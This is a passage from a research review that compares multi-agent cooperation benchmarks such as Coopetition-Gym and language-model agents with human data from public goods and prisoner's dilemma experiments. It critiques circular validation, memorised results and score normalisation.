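Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% in the first wave of experiments and from 74% to 82% in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where universal free-riding scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1. In the four-player game described earlier, average earnings of 26 tokens would score 0.5. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a decline that could be due to chance.

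Results differed greatly between games. In the second wave, punishment raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81 under one set of rules and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 under another. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that punishment will raise contributions among participants like these, but a prediction that it will make groups better off must specify the conditions.

Some of the conditions are now known. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a regression model to the first wave and used it to predict group earnings with punishment in 20 new games. The model accounted for 53% of the variance, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. With only 20 games, the model's lead over the academics is somewhat uncertain. Communication mattered most, since scrambling that feature raised the model's prediction error by 60%, compared with 18% for framing and 11.5%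 for the number of rounds.

The effects of many features depended on other features of the game. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. Starting the game with the money in the pool made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or nothing. Reproducing one of these reversals would be a much harder test for an environment than reproducing an average effect.

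### Shared resources and the choice of rules

Communication also matters in games where players harvest from a common stock. In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied such a game with costly punishment and, in some sessions, face-to-face discussion beforehand. The groups stayed together and did not know when the game would end. Fehr and Gächter note that punishing could therefore be profitable, because it might restrain others in later rounds.

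In a 2010 experiment by Marco Janssen and colleagues, people collected tokens that grew back on a shared screen. Punishment did not increase the total harvest unless players could also communicate. The experiment is a closer human counterpart to a grid world such as Harvest than any public goods game is.

In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let participants choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided sanctions at first but later moved to the group that had them. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which adapts this design for language models, reports that 92.9% of people were in the sanctioning group by the final periods. The shift toward the sanctioning group is a better test than the final share, because an agent that always picks that group ends up close to the human figure without responding to anything in the game.

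In the version for language models, the move also changes the dilemma. The game multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and divides it among that group's members, so an agent gets back 0.8 of each unit it contributes in a group of two but only 0.23 in a group of seven. Researchers who compare contributions should therefore report each group's size.

### The chance of meeting again

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Experimenters often let the game continue after each round with probability δ, so the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants.

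They rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −ℓ. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. Continued cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − δ) on average, while defection yields 1 + g once and nothing more. Cooperation pays if

δ ≥ g / (1 + g).

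With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. But a player may doubt that the partner will cooperate at all. If the partner is equally likely to defect in every round, cooperation pays only if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ).

Here ℓ is 0.5, so the threshold rises to 0.6.

People respond to both thresholds, though loosely. In their seventh repeated game, 14% of participants cooperated in the opening round when δ was below the first threshold, and 49% cooperated when it was above. When δ also met the stricter threshold, 56% cooperated.

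Experience strengthens the effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated opening-round cooperation for a game where g and ℓ are both 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.5.

| Probability that the game continues | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The estimates for the fifteenth game come from fewer than half of the participants because many experiments ended earlier. The pattern is still a demanding test. As people gain experience, they cooperate less when the game is likely to end and more when it is likely to continue, so an agent that simply grows more or less cooperative over time cannot reproduce both trends. The test also requires agents with comparable experience, because people playing their first game hardly respond to δ, the probability that the game continues after each round.

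A fixed number of rounds is not a substitute for a random ending. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. The evidence is weaker for public goods games. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment in which a random ending did not raise average contributions, although contributions fell less between the first and last rounds.

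### Which details have to match

PublicGoods-v0 looks like a close match for Fehr and Gächter's game because the return is 0.4 in both. Several other details differ.

| Detail | Fehr and Gächter, stable groups without punishment | PublicGoods-v0, default version |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 4 | 5 |
| Rounds | 10 | 100 |
| Information about others | The group's total contribution | Individual contributions, trust and reputation |
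| What players earn or learn from | Their own payoff | A reward that may include loyalty terms |

The difference in the number of rounds is a serious obstacle to comparing agents with people. PublicGoods-v0 lasts 100 rounds, but even the longest games of Alsobay and colleagues lasted 30, so they provide no human data for the last 70. A designer can shorten the game to ten rounds, but has to train the agents at that length too, because agents that expect 90 more rounds have a different reason to contribute. The agents should also know as much about when the game will end as the people did.

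Anonymity determines whether players can form reputations. In the stable groups with punishment, Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so players could not follow one person from round to round. An agent that sees its partners in a fixed order can reward or punish them for what they did in earlier rounds. This makes a comparison with anonymous players misleading, though a fixed order may be sensible in a game about business partners.

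The price of punishment also varies between experiments that seem alike. Under Fehr and Gächter's rule, the first punishment point against a free-rider who earns 44 tokens removes 4.4 tokens and costs the punisher 1, while the tenth removes another 4.4 but costs 5. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment in 16 cities, each token spent removed three. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives agents the three-for-one rule but uses Fehr and Gächter's result as the human reference. Herrmann and colleagues' experiment would be a closer match.

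A mismatch in the cost or strength of punishment may not matter much. Alsobay and colleagues found that these two features hardly helped to predict the effect of punishment, though they acknowledge that their model may have missed something. It is more important to match whether players can chat. The size of the stakes may also matter less than chat. In the data of Dal Bó and Fréchette, multiplying all the payoffs by a constant had no significant effect on cooperation, so an endowment of 50 instead of 20 is probably harmless as long as the return stays the same.

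### A graded test

Matching a single average is easy. The table compares three simple policies with people in the ordinary four-player game.

| Policy | First round | Tenth round | Response to a higher return | Response to the option to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 10 | 10 | 10 | None | None |
| Contribute a random amount | 10 on average | 10 on average | None | None |
| Start at 10, then give 80% of the last average | 10 | 1.3 | None | None |
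| People | 8 to 12 on average | Mostly 0 | Contribute more | Contribute more in 11 of 16 cities |

All three policies match the human starting level, and the third also matches the decline. None of them responds to a change in the payoffs, so changing the rules is a stronger test. A designer can adjust an agent until its average contribution is right, but the same agent's contributions must then move in the right direction after each change. If they went up or down at random, the agent would match five independent predictions only 3% of the time.

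The comparison can be graded, starting with the easiest requirement:

1. **Direction.** Contributions rise with the return and fall over the rounds, and cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rises with the chance of another round.
2. **Size.** The changes are about as large as in people. The option to punish changed average contributions by between −0.7 and +9.2 tokens across the 16 cities, so the designer has to choose a reference population or accept a wide range.
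3. **Path.** Contributions start near half, decline within ten rounds and recover after a restart.
4. **Spread.** Individual agents differ as much as people do. For example, about half of the players in stable groups contribute nothing in the last round without punishment.

To compare the size of a finding in agents and people, Bin Tareaf uses an equivalence test with a margin fixed before the first run. The lack of a significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment will often fail to detect one. For public goods contributions, the margin is 10 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference between agents and people must lie entirely within ±10 points. If agents contribute 54% and people 50%, with an interval from −4 to +12 points, the agents fail because the interval extends beyond +10, even though the averages are similar.

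Comparing the spread of agents' choices with that of people's choices requires a measure that covers whole distributions. Bin Tareaf uses one such measure, the Wasserstein distance, for another game. It is the average amount choices would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every agent contributes 10 tokens, while half of the people contribute 0 and half contribute 20, the averages are identical but the distance is 10 tokens, half of the possible range.

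Designers should also keep some human results out of the tuning process, because a model with enough adjustable weights can fit all the results its designer knows. The 20 games in the second wave of Alsobay and colleagues' experiments are well suited to this. Designers whose suite supports punishment and chat could run agents through the same pairs of games and, for each pair, compare the change in the agents' earnings with the change in the humans' earnings. They should not expect a perfect match, since only about 37% of the variation in the measured human effects reflects real differences between the games. They could still check whether the agents predict the human results better than the academics did.

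## What does agreement with human data show about a benchmark?

Designers who call a benchmark validated may mean that people behave in its environments as they do in the laboratory, that artificial agents behave like people in those environments, or that the parameters reproduce the history of a real partnership. These claims need different evidence and justify different uses.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it justifies |
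|---|---|---|
| People play this environment as they play the laboratory game | Human participants in the environment itself | Using laboratory results as a reference for the environment |
| Agents in this environment behave like people | Agents and people under the same rules, compared on averages, spread and responses to changes | Using the agents to predict what people would do |
| The parameters reproduce a historical case | A model fixed before the comparison, and rival models to compare it with | Using the model to study that case, and perhaps similar ones |

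Agents need to behave like people only if the goal is to simulate people. In a public goods game, a team of agents that contributed everything in every round would solve the cooperation problem, but it would imitate people badly, because their contributions typically decline over the rounds. Agents that closely reproduced this decline would be good substitutes for human participants but would cooperate poorly.

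Human results still help in a test of ability, because they show how much cooperation competent players reach under the same rules. They matter more if the agents will work with people, because an agent that has only met partners who contribute everything may cope badly with a free-rider.

The Coopetition-Gym documentation for PublicGoods-v0 pairs each of the four human findings listed earlier with a feature of the suite: the 50% contribution with a baseline comparison, the decline with loyalty, punishment with exclusion, and communication with trust. It reports no contribution data from people or agents, so these pairings are hypotheses. Some are doubtful, since the environment's parameters include no rule for excluding anyone, and a trust level is a poor substitute for communication. Pant and Yu also describe an optional stage in which agents pay to reduce a free-rider's payoff, but the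 documented parameters don't include it.

### Scoring a model against history

Four of Coopetition-Gym's environments model real cases: the Samsung-Sony joint venture, the Renault-Nissan car alliance, the volunteers who develop the Apache web server, and Apple's App Store. Pant and Yu report that the simulations agree with history on 81.7% to 98.3% of the available points. They describe a 60-item rubric that two independent analysts code against historical records. Neither their validation section nor their calibration appendix reports how often the analysts agreed, so readers cannot tell whether a third analyst would reach similar scores.

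The Apache case illustrates what such a rubric can reward. Yu and Pant divide the project's history from 1995 to 2023 into four phases and award up to 15 points for each:

- 3 points if the calculation settles reliably on an answer
- 4 if the predicted effort ranks correctly among the phases
- 4 if it fits the historical description of the phase
- 4 if the change from phase to phase goes the right way.

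Yu and Pant award the model all 60 points. Any model with a stable solution would earn the first 12, and the other 48 depend largely on one fact, that contributors' effort fell over time. The model predicts average efforts of 50.0, 35.9, 14.5 and 11.5 in the four phases.

The decline follows from the assumptions and inputs of Yu and Pant's model. The model assumes that loyal members work harder and that members of large teams work less. Yu and Pant then enter an average loyalty that falls from 0.82 to 0.45 and a team that grows from 8 people to about 50. A one-line model in which effort is proportional to loyalty would also predict a decline, but they don't compare their model with one like that.

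The model's inputs also depend on the outcome it predicts. Yu and Pant raise the loyalty score of Roy Fielding, one of the founders, to 0.95 because he reviewed code and wrote documentation that brought little personal benefit. The model then predicts that loyal members contribute a great deal. Yu and Pant also calibrated the default strengths of the two loyalty effects on the Apache case, the same case they used to test the model.

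Even the figure of 50.0 for the first phase is probably a cap applied in the calculation. With the printed parameters, the formula gives each of the eight founders an ideal effort of about 290. Yu and Pant state a maximum of 10, but the reported prediction suggests that they used 50. In that case, any average loyalty above about 0.44 would have produced the same prediction, so the first phase hardly tests the loyalty estimate of 0.82.

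### Fitting and testing on the same joint venture

Yu and Pant chose their model of the Samsung-Sony case by its score. They first used a power function for the value of an investment and tried several strengths of synergy between the firms. The best version scored 46 out of 60. It predicted that the partnership would raise cooperation by 166%, far above the 15% to 50% they take from the historical record. They then tried logarithmic functions, the best of which scored 58 and predicted an increase of 41%.

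Choosing a function this way is ordinary calibration, but the score then measures how well the model fits the case used to choose the function. Testing the model would require a second joint venture, with the function and its parameters fixed in advance. The scored model also differs slightly from the published environment. Yu and Pant rounded the weights on the partner's payoff to 0.8 and 0.6 for these experiments, whereas the environment uses 0.86 and 0.64.

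Yu and Pant support the choice with more than 22,000 simulation trials and a difference between the two functions of almost ten standard deviations. These results show that the two functions produce different behavior in simulation, but the historical evidence still consists of one joint venture.

Yu and Pant did no statistical fitting for Renault-Nissan. They used rubrics to turn written accounts of the alliance into parameters, then checked whether simulated trust rose and fell as those accounts describe. This was reasonable because nobody measured trust between the two firms over the 25 years. But the parameters and the expected outcome come from the same kind of source, and an analyst who knows about the 2018 crisis may choose parameters that produce a crisis.

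The timing of this environment also needs checking. Pant and Yu say that each of its 60 steps is a quarter of a year, so a run that begins in 1999 ends around 2014. They also say that the run includes the crisis, but the crisis began in November 2018 with the arrest of the alliance's head, Carlos Ghosn.

Agreement with laboratory research can be circular as well. Yu and Pant report that their best trust settings exactly match the finding that trust falls three times as fast as it rises, but those settings already include that ratio as an input.

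### Conflicting scores and what they support

The published scores do not agree with one another.

| Case | Score in Yu and Pant's reports | Score in Pant and Yu's report on Coopetition-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung-Sony | 58/60, and 45/60 in the trust report | 59/60, and 58/60 in one table |
| Renault-Nissan | 49/60 | 49/60 |
| Apache | 60/60 | 52/60 |
| Apple App Store | 43/51 | 48/55 |

Pant and Yu give 98.3% for both Samsung-Sony scores, 58 and 59 out of 60, but 58 out of 60 is 96.7%. A footnote attributes the 59 to a one-point change during peer review, yet it also lists the earlier preprint's score as 59, when it was 58. This one-point difference hardly matters. The Apache score matters more because it dropped by eight points, and Pant and Yu don't explain why in their validation section. The App Store rubric has 55 points in Coopetition-Gym and 51 in the Yu and Pant report that the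 environment is based on, so even the number of items changed.

The score for a case may also apply to a different model from the one users run. The historical comparison for Apache covers 28 years and a team that grows to about 50 people, but the environment in Pant and Yu's own experiments has five agents and covers 60 months.

Pant and Yu advise readers who want results that generalise to treat the four cases as "existence proofs", each a single path through the parameter space. That description is fair, because the cases show that the model produces a pattern like the documented one for some parameters, but not how many other patterns it could produce. A model flexible enough to fit any history would score well on all four rubrics. Pant and Yu go further in the report's abstract, where they say the cases establish that the mechanisms capture dynamics observable in the real world.

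A simple control that would help decide between these readings is to score each calibrated model against the history of a different case with the same kind of rubric. If the Renault-Nissan model earned 45 points on the Samsung-Sony history, its 49 points on its own history would mean little. If it earned 15, the rubric would at least distinguish one partnership from another. Pant and Yu mention an analysis of discrimination, but it concerns reward settings, and they report no results.

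Even a convincing match with historical data would be evidence about the model's parameters, not about the agents that researchers later train in it. Sixteen algorithms trained under three rewards can behave in many different ways in the Samsung-Sony environment, and most of those behaviors may be nothing like what Samsung or Sony did.

### Groups that match and individuals that do not

Several research groups have compared language models directly with people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts Gürerk's experiment, described earlier, in which players chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens and could spend each one to raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. The table gives some of the paper's results.

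| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishment relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama's average contribution is almost the same as people's. But people punished more than they rewarded, while Llama used about 17 times as much reward as punishment. The share of each model's agents in the sanctioning group is an average over all 15 rounds, so at least 94% of the Llama agents must have chosen that group in the first round. Llama therefore ended up near the human figures without people's gradual move towards sanctions.

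In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each round, players in a network chose whether to cooperate with all of their neighbours or defect against all of them. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, players' neighbours changed every round.

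Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its overall results were closest to the human results. Its agreement with the human average is therefore partly a result of selection. Comparing the differences between individual players is a fairer test.

| Condition | People: average cooperation | Llama 4: average cooperation | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
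|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Unequal network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Unequal network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

(The spread is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.)

The averages differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and in both people and agents cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The match is much weaker for individuals. The human group included people who cooperated often and people who hardly ever did, whereas the simulated population resembles hundreds of copies of one player. If identical players each had a 29% probability of cooperating in every round, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a spread of 6.4 points after 50 rounds, close to the 6.9 for Llama 4 on the grid.

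Only the unequal network without reshuffling has a spread close to the human one. The network itself may account for part of that spread, because a player with 16 neighbours faces a different situation from a player with two. Giving agents on the grid random sampling temperatures, which makes some agents' replies more variable than others', did not remove the difference between agents and people, and neither did switching to Qwen3-32B.

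Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, since some people in the original experiment may have done so. On the fixed unequal network, this raised the correlation between human and simulated paths of cooperation from 0.62 to 0.74. When the neighbours in that network changed every round, adding random players lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.33. In both cases, the agents did not respond to their neighbours' previous choices the way people did.

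These differences limit what the simulation can predict. It may give a reasonable estimate of total cooperation in a similar network, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when the most cooperative tenth of the players leave, because the simulated population has few players who cooperate much more than the rest.

### Starting like people and continuing differently

Bin Tareaf compared 12 open-weight models with people in five games, using the equivalence margins described earlier. In the public goods game, first-round contributions were equivalent to the human reference of 50% for eight of the eleven models with enough data. By the tenth round, no model was equivalent to the human reference of 15%. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in both rounds, like the "always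 contribute 10" policy in the previous section.

A simple program for conditional cooperation did far better, with contributions that fell from 48% to 7% in the same environment. The language models also responded differently to punishment, and in four of nine models the option to punish significantly lowered contributions in the final round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

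*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers an explanation for the missing decline. In level-k theory, a level-0 player has no strategy, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to players one level below. The usual illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Continuing this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, but people's first guesses cluster near 37.

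Teo hypothesizes that a language model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps to it, while people revise their expectations as they see what others do. To test this, Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording, and compared their contributions with the round-by-round contributions of 96 people in St. Gallen from experiments by Herrmann and colleagues. The human contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

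Another experiment changed what the agents knew about the end of the game. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when they knew the number of rounds, as theory predicts. But when the instructions announced the last round, they did not defect in it. The agents seem to have responded to the kind of game and ignored their position in it. Such an agent could pass a test that compares a fixed ending with a random one. A test that varies the probability of another round, as in the data of Dal Bó and Fréchette, would be harder to pass with a single remembered association.

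Not all language models play statically. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in 38 games, in which models defected in the last round of fixed-length games. Teo's own data cover one model family, and other models or prompts may produce different behavior.

Raising the temperature widened the spread of first-round contributions, but a spread like that of human players may have a different cause. Suppose half of a human group always contributes 0 and the other half always contributes 20, while every agent picks 0 or 20 at random each round. The distributions in any single round look the same. But over ten rounds, each person averages 0 or 20, while most agents average close to 10. Researchers therefore need to follow individuals across rounds before concluding that a group of agents has the same mixture of types as a group of people.

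### Remembered games

A language model may also match human data because its training text describes the experiment. A reinforcement learner trained from scratch has no such text to draw on, but its designer may have adjusted the rewards until it reproduced the known human result.

To test whether a model is remembering a famous result or calculating from the payoffs, researchers can change the payoffs so that copying the result is no longer a good strategy. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so the responder should reject every offer below 40.

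An agent that remembers the human threshold and one that calculates will both reject an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. Only offers between about 30 and 40 separate the two explanations. Such offers never came up in most models' own games, so Bin Tareaf presented every model with the same schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50.

An average rejection rate would hide how differently the models responded to the new payoffs. One of the twelve, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had the threshold that the new payoffs required. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to the human threshold than to the one the new payoffs required. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

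Bin Tareaf found a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma after changing the payoffs so that cooperation was always best, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were repeating the usual pattern of play from the ordinary game. Asking models whether they recognised an experiment was less informative, because their answers did not predict how they played.

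Researchers can change a game's stories and labels as well as its payoffs. This is especially useful for Coopetition-Gym's historical cases, because a language model has probably read about Samsung and Sony. One version could give the firms invented names. Another could keep the real names but swap the weights, so that Samsung is the more dependent partner. An agent that still treated Sony as the more dependent partner would be following the history rather than the game's rules.

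Small changes in wording can also alter behaviour without changing the game. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. A match with human data under one order may therefore disappear under the other. Such large effects were uncommon. Changes that only rearranged the same information had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as a selfish personality or an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points.

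The way a game is presented can also suggest a false explanation of the results. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to settle on a shared name. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and several models agreed from the first interaction, as if they had recalled a known result without negotiating. When each agent received its own shuffled list, most models still agreed reliably but needed about 1.5 to 2.6 times as many interactions. They shared a preference for a certain name, and the common order had hidden the negotiation that took place when the lists differed.

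### People in the same environment

None of these comparisons shows how people would behave in a benchmark's own environments. Finding out requires people to play them, which used to mean building a separate version of each game for human players, with its own screens, networking and data collection. Any difference between the versions could then explain a difference in behaviour between people and agents.

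*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two tools that let people and agents use the same code. CoGrid is a library for building grid worlds that can run on fast hardware to train agents and then in a web browser. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns environments into online experiments, with waiting rooms, participant matching, surveys and data collection. Groups can contain any mixture of people and agents.

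In real-time games, internet delays can affect cooperation, for example by making a helpful move arrive too late. The Multi-User Gymnasium reduces this problem by running the game in each participant's browser. Each browser continues without waiting for the other players' inputs, and if a late input changes what should have happened, it rewinds and corrects the game.

McKee and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier, in their 2021 study of reputation. People and reinforcement learners played versions of the waste-clearing game Cleanup. Agents with an added reward for a good reputation learned to take turns cleaning, and human groups also took turns when members could see who had contributed. Comparing timing and movement is more demanding than comparing average contributions, but the differences in parameters noted earlier weaken this comparison.

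Coopetition-Gym would be convenient for such an experiment because its environments support PettingZoo, a common software interface for multi-agent games, and the Multi-User Gymnasium accepts that interface. Researchers could randomly assign groups of four people to play ten rounds of either the ordinary public goods game or PublicGoods-v0 with the same return, and pay all participants according to their payoffs. The groups playing PublicGoods-v0 would also see the individual contributions, trust levels and reputations that the agents observe.

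If contributions began near half and fell in both games, the extra information would have made little difference to people, and the laboratory results would be a reasonable reference. If contributions stayed high in PublicGoods-v0, the laboratory decline would be the wrong standard for its agents, and researchers should instead compare them with the people who played PublicGoods-v0.

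## How can strategies learned in different games be compared?

In every Coopetition-Gym environment, an agent's action is a number between zero and a maximum that represents how much it cooperates. Pant and Yu argue that this common scale lets researchers compare learned policies directly across environments. One clear benefit is that scores cannot differ just because one environment has more complicated controls. But the same number can be generous in one game and selfish in another.

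### The same action in different games

In a linear public goods game, a selfish player contributes nothing, so contributing 60% is generous. In the four-agent team production game, selfish agents work at about 68% of the maximum, as calculated earlier, so agents working at 60% do less than selfish agents would.

A simple index takes this into account:

index = (action − equilibrium) / (optimum − equilibrium)

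The normalized score is 0 for selfish play and 1 for the level that is best for the group. A 60% action scores (0.60 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.60 in the public goods game and (0.60 − 0.685) / (1 − 0.685) = −0.27 in team production, where it is below the selfish level. The table includes team production with more agents and the other constants unchanged.

| Game | Selfish level | Index at 40% | Index at 60% |
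|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| TrustDilemma-v0, single round | 35% | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Team production, four agents | 68% | −0.90 | −0.27 |
| Team production, five agents | 26% | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Team production, six agents | 12% | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The selfish level falls steeply as the team grows because each agent receives a smaller share of what its effort produces. So the same 60% is below the selfish level in a team of four but well above it in a team of six.

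This affects Pant and Yu's report that ISAC, the strongest independent learner, settles at 35% to 45% cooperation in the collective-action tier. They interpret this as cooperation where theory predicts free-riding, but by the formula, selfish agents in a team of four would exert far more than 40% effort. The 40% figure is also hard to reconcile with ISAC's reported returns, which are slightly above those of the best constant action. Four agents at 40% effort would earn 114 each per round, compared with 205 at full effort. Either the effort figures are wrong or the environment does not follow the printed formula.

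The index is accurate only if the equilibrium and optimum used to calculate it are correct. With the incorrect equilibrium of 3.53, the 60% action in team production would score 0.57 instead of −0.27. Researchers also have to say whether they calculated the equilibrium from payoffs or from the training reward. Under integrated reward, the weights on partners' payoffs can make full effort each agent's best choice, in which case 60% would indicate poor learning. The index is undefined if the equilibrium and the optimum are the same.

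### Averages and percentage gaps

Comparing returns avoids the problem of interpreting actions, but returns vary widely in scale between environments. In the collective-action tier, ApacheProject dominates the averages. An algorithm that doubled ISAC's return in the other four environments but got 15% less in ApacheProject would have a lower tier average than ISAC. ApacheProject also inflates the standard deviation, which for ISAC is 2,278,640, against an average of 1,272,300. This spread mostly reflects differences between environments rather than erratic training, since ISAC's return is 5.5 million in ApacheProject and between 91,000 and 425,000 in each of the other four.

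Some averages also cover different sets of environments. MeanFieldAC has the highest average in the interdependence tier, 69,623, just ahead of COMA's 69,613. But MeanFieldAC needs at least three agents, so its average covers only two of the five environments included in COMA's.

Pant and Yu also compare each agent with a reference policy derived from game theory:

gap = 100 × (agent's return − reference return) / |reference return|

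This gives a small environment as much influence as a large one, but the reference policy means different things in different tiers. In the interdependence tier, it is the selfish equilibrium, and ISAC's average return is about 240% above it. In the collective-action tier, it is an upper bound, and ISAC's average return is within 2% of it. The reference policy earns only slightly more than random play in the interdependence tier, so these percentages don't show that ISAC does much better there.

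The gap also changes when a constant is added to every payoff, even though the game's incentives stay the same. In the four-player public goods game from earlier, each player earns 20 tokens if everyone free-rides and 32 if everyone cooperates fully. A group that earns 26 each is 19% below the optimum. If the experimenter gives every player another 100 tokens, the same behaviour leaves the group less than 5% below the optimum. When the reference return is close to zero, even a trivial difference produces a very large percentage gap.

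When a learned policy scores only slightly above a reference policy, the comparison depends on measuring the reference precisely. In Pant and Yu's table of individual environments, ISAC scores 0.6% to 1.3% above the reference policy used as an upper bound in all five collective-action environments. Pant and Yu conclude that ISAC learned to vary its actions in ways no constant policy can match. However, their table of tier averages puts ISAC 1.8% below the same bound. ISAC's average is almost identical in the two tables, but the reference policy's average differs by 2.8%, more than twice the largest reported advantage.

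### Scaling between two bounds

A score with both a lower and an upper bound is usually better:

score = (return − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

In the public goods example, the group that earns 26 scores 0.5 with or without the extra 100 tokens. The bounds still have to be correct. In team production, purely selfish agents earn 161 per round and should score 0. If a designer uses 36, the payoff at the incorrect equilibrium, as the lower bound, the selfish agents score 0.74.

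Studies also choose different bounds. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use the lowest and highest total payoffs a group can reach. They had three language models write strategies as computer code, then simulated a population of users who tended to copy whatever earned more. Groups of 64 ended with a score of 4% in a public goods game and 23% in a collective risk game.

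The second result looks much better, but it is not. In the collective risk game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it towards preventing a disaster, and everyone receives two units if at least half contribute. The worst outcome is for 31 of 64 players to contribute, because their contributions are wasted. The group then earns 33 units per round. It earns 64 if nobody contributes and 160 if exactly half do. Universal defection therefore scores

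(64 − 33) / (160 − 33) = 24%.

Both populations had ended up close to universal defection, which scores 0 in the public goods game. The collective risk game also shows why a benchmark should not simply reward more cooperation. If all 64 players contribute, the score is 75% because half of the contributions were unnecessary.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales scores so that universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. This makes group results easier to interpret, but an individual's score can fall outside that range. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After rescaling, that defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. An individual score above 1 may therefore indicate exploitation. Designers can prevent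 many misreadings by publishing the scores for universal defection, universal cooperation and random play alongside their agents' scores.

### Combining ranks by voting

Another way to handle different payoff scales is to rank the algorithms within each environment or tier, ignoring the size of the returns, and then combine the rankings. In a Borda count, the last-placed algorithm in each ranking gets no points, the next gets one, and so on.

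The table ranks the algorithms by applying a Borda count to Pant and Yu's tier averages, with one vote per tier. The result can depend on which other algorithms are included. Of the four algorithms, only ISAC does not pool information during training.

| Algorithms included | Points for ISAC | Points for COMA |
|---|---|---|
| ISAC, COMA, QMIX, MASAC | 9 | 9 |
| ISAC, COMA, MASAC | 6 | 5 |
| ISAC, COMA, QMIX | 5 | 6 |

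Leaving out QMIX puts ISAC ahead of COMA, and leaving out MASAC puts COMA ahead, although neither change affects how either one performed. Comparing the two directly avoids this problem but gives a tie, since each has the higher average in two tiers.

Voting also treats a ten-point difference the same as a million-point difference, and it counts trust five times if a suite has five similar trust games. Voting is useful for checking whether one environment drives a ranking, but scaled scores for each environment are more informative.

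### Rankings that change with the reward

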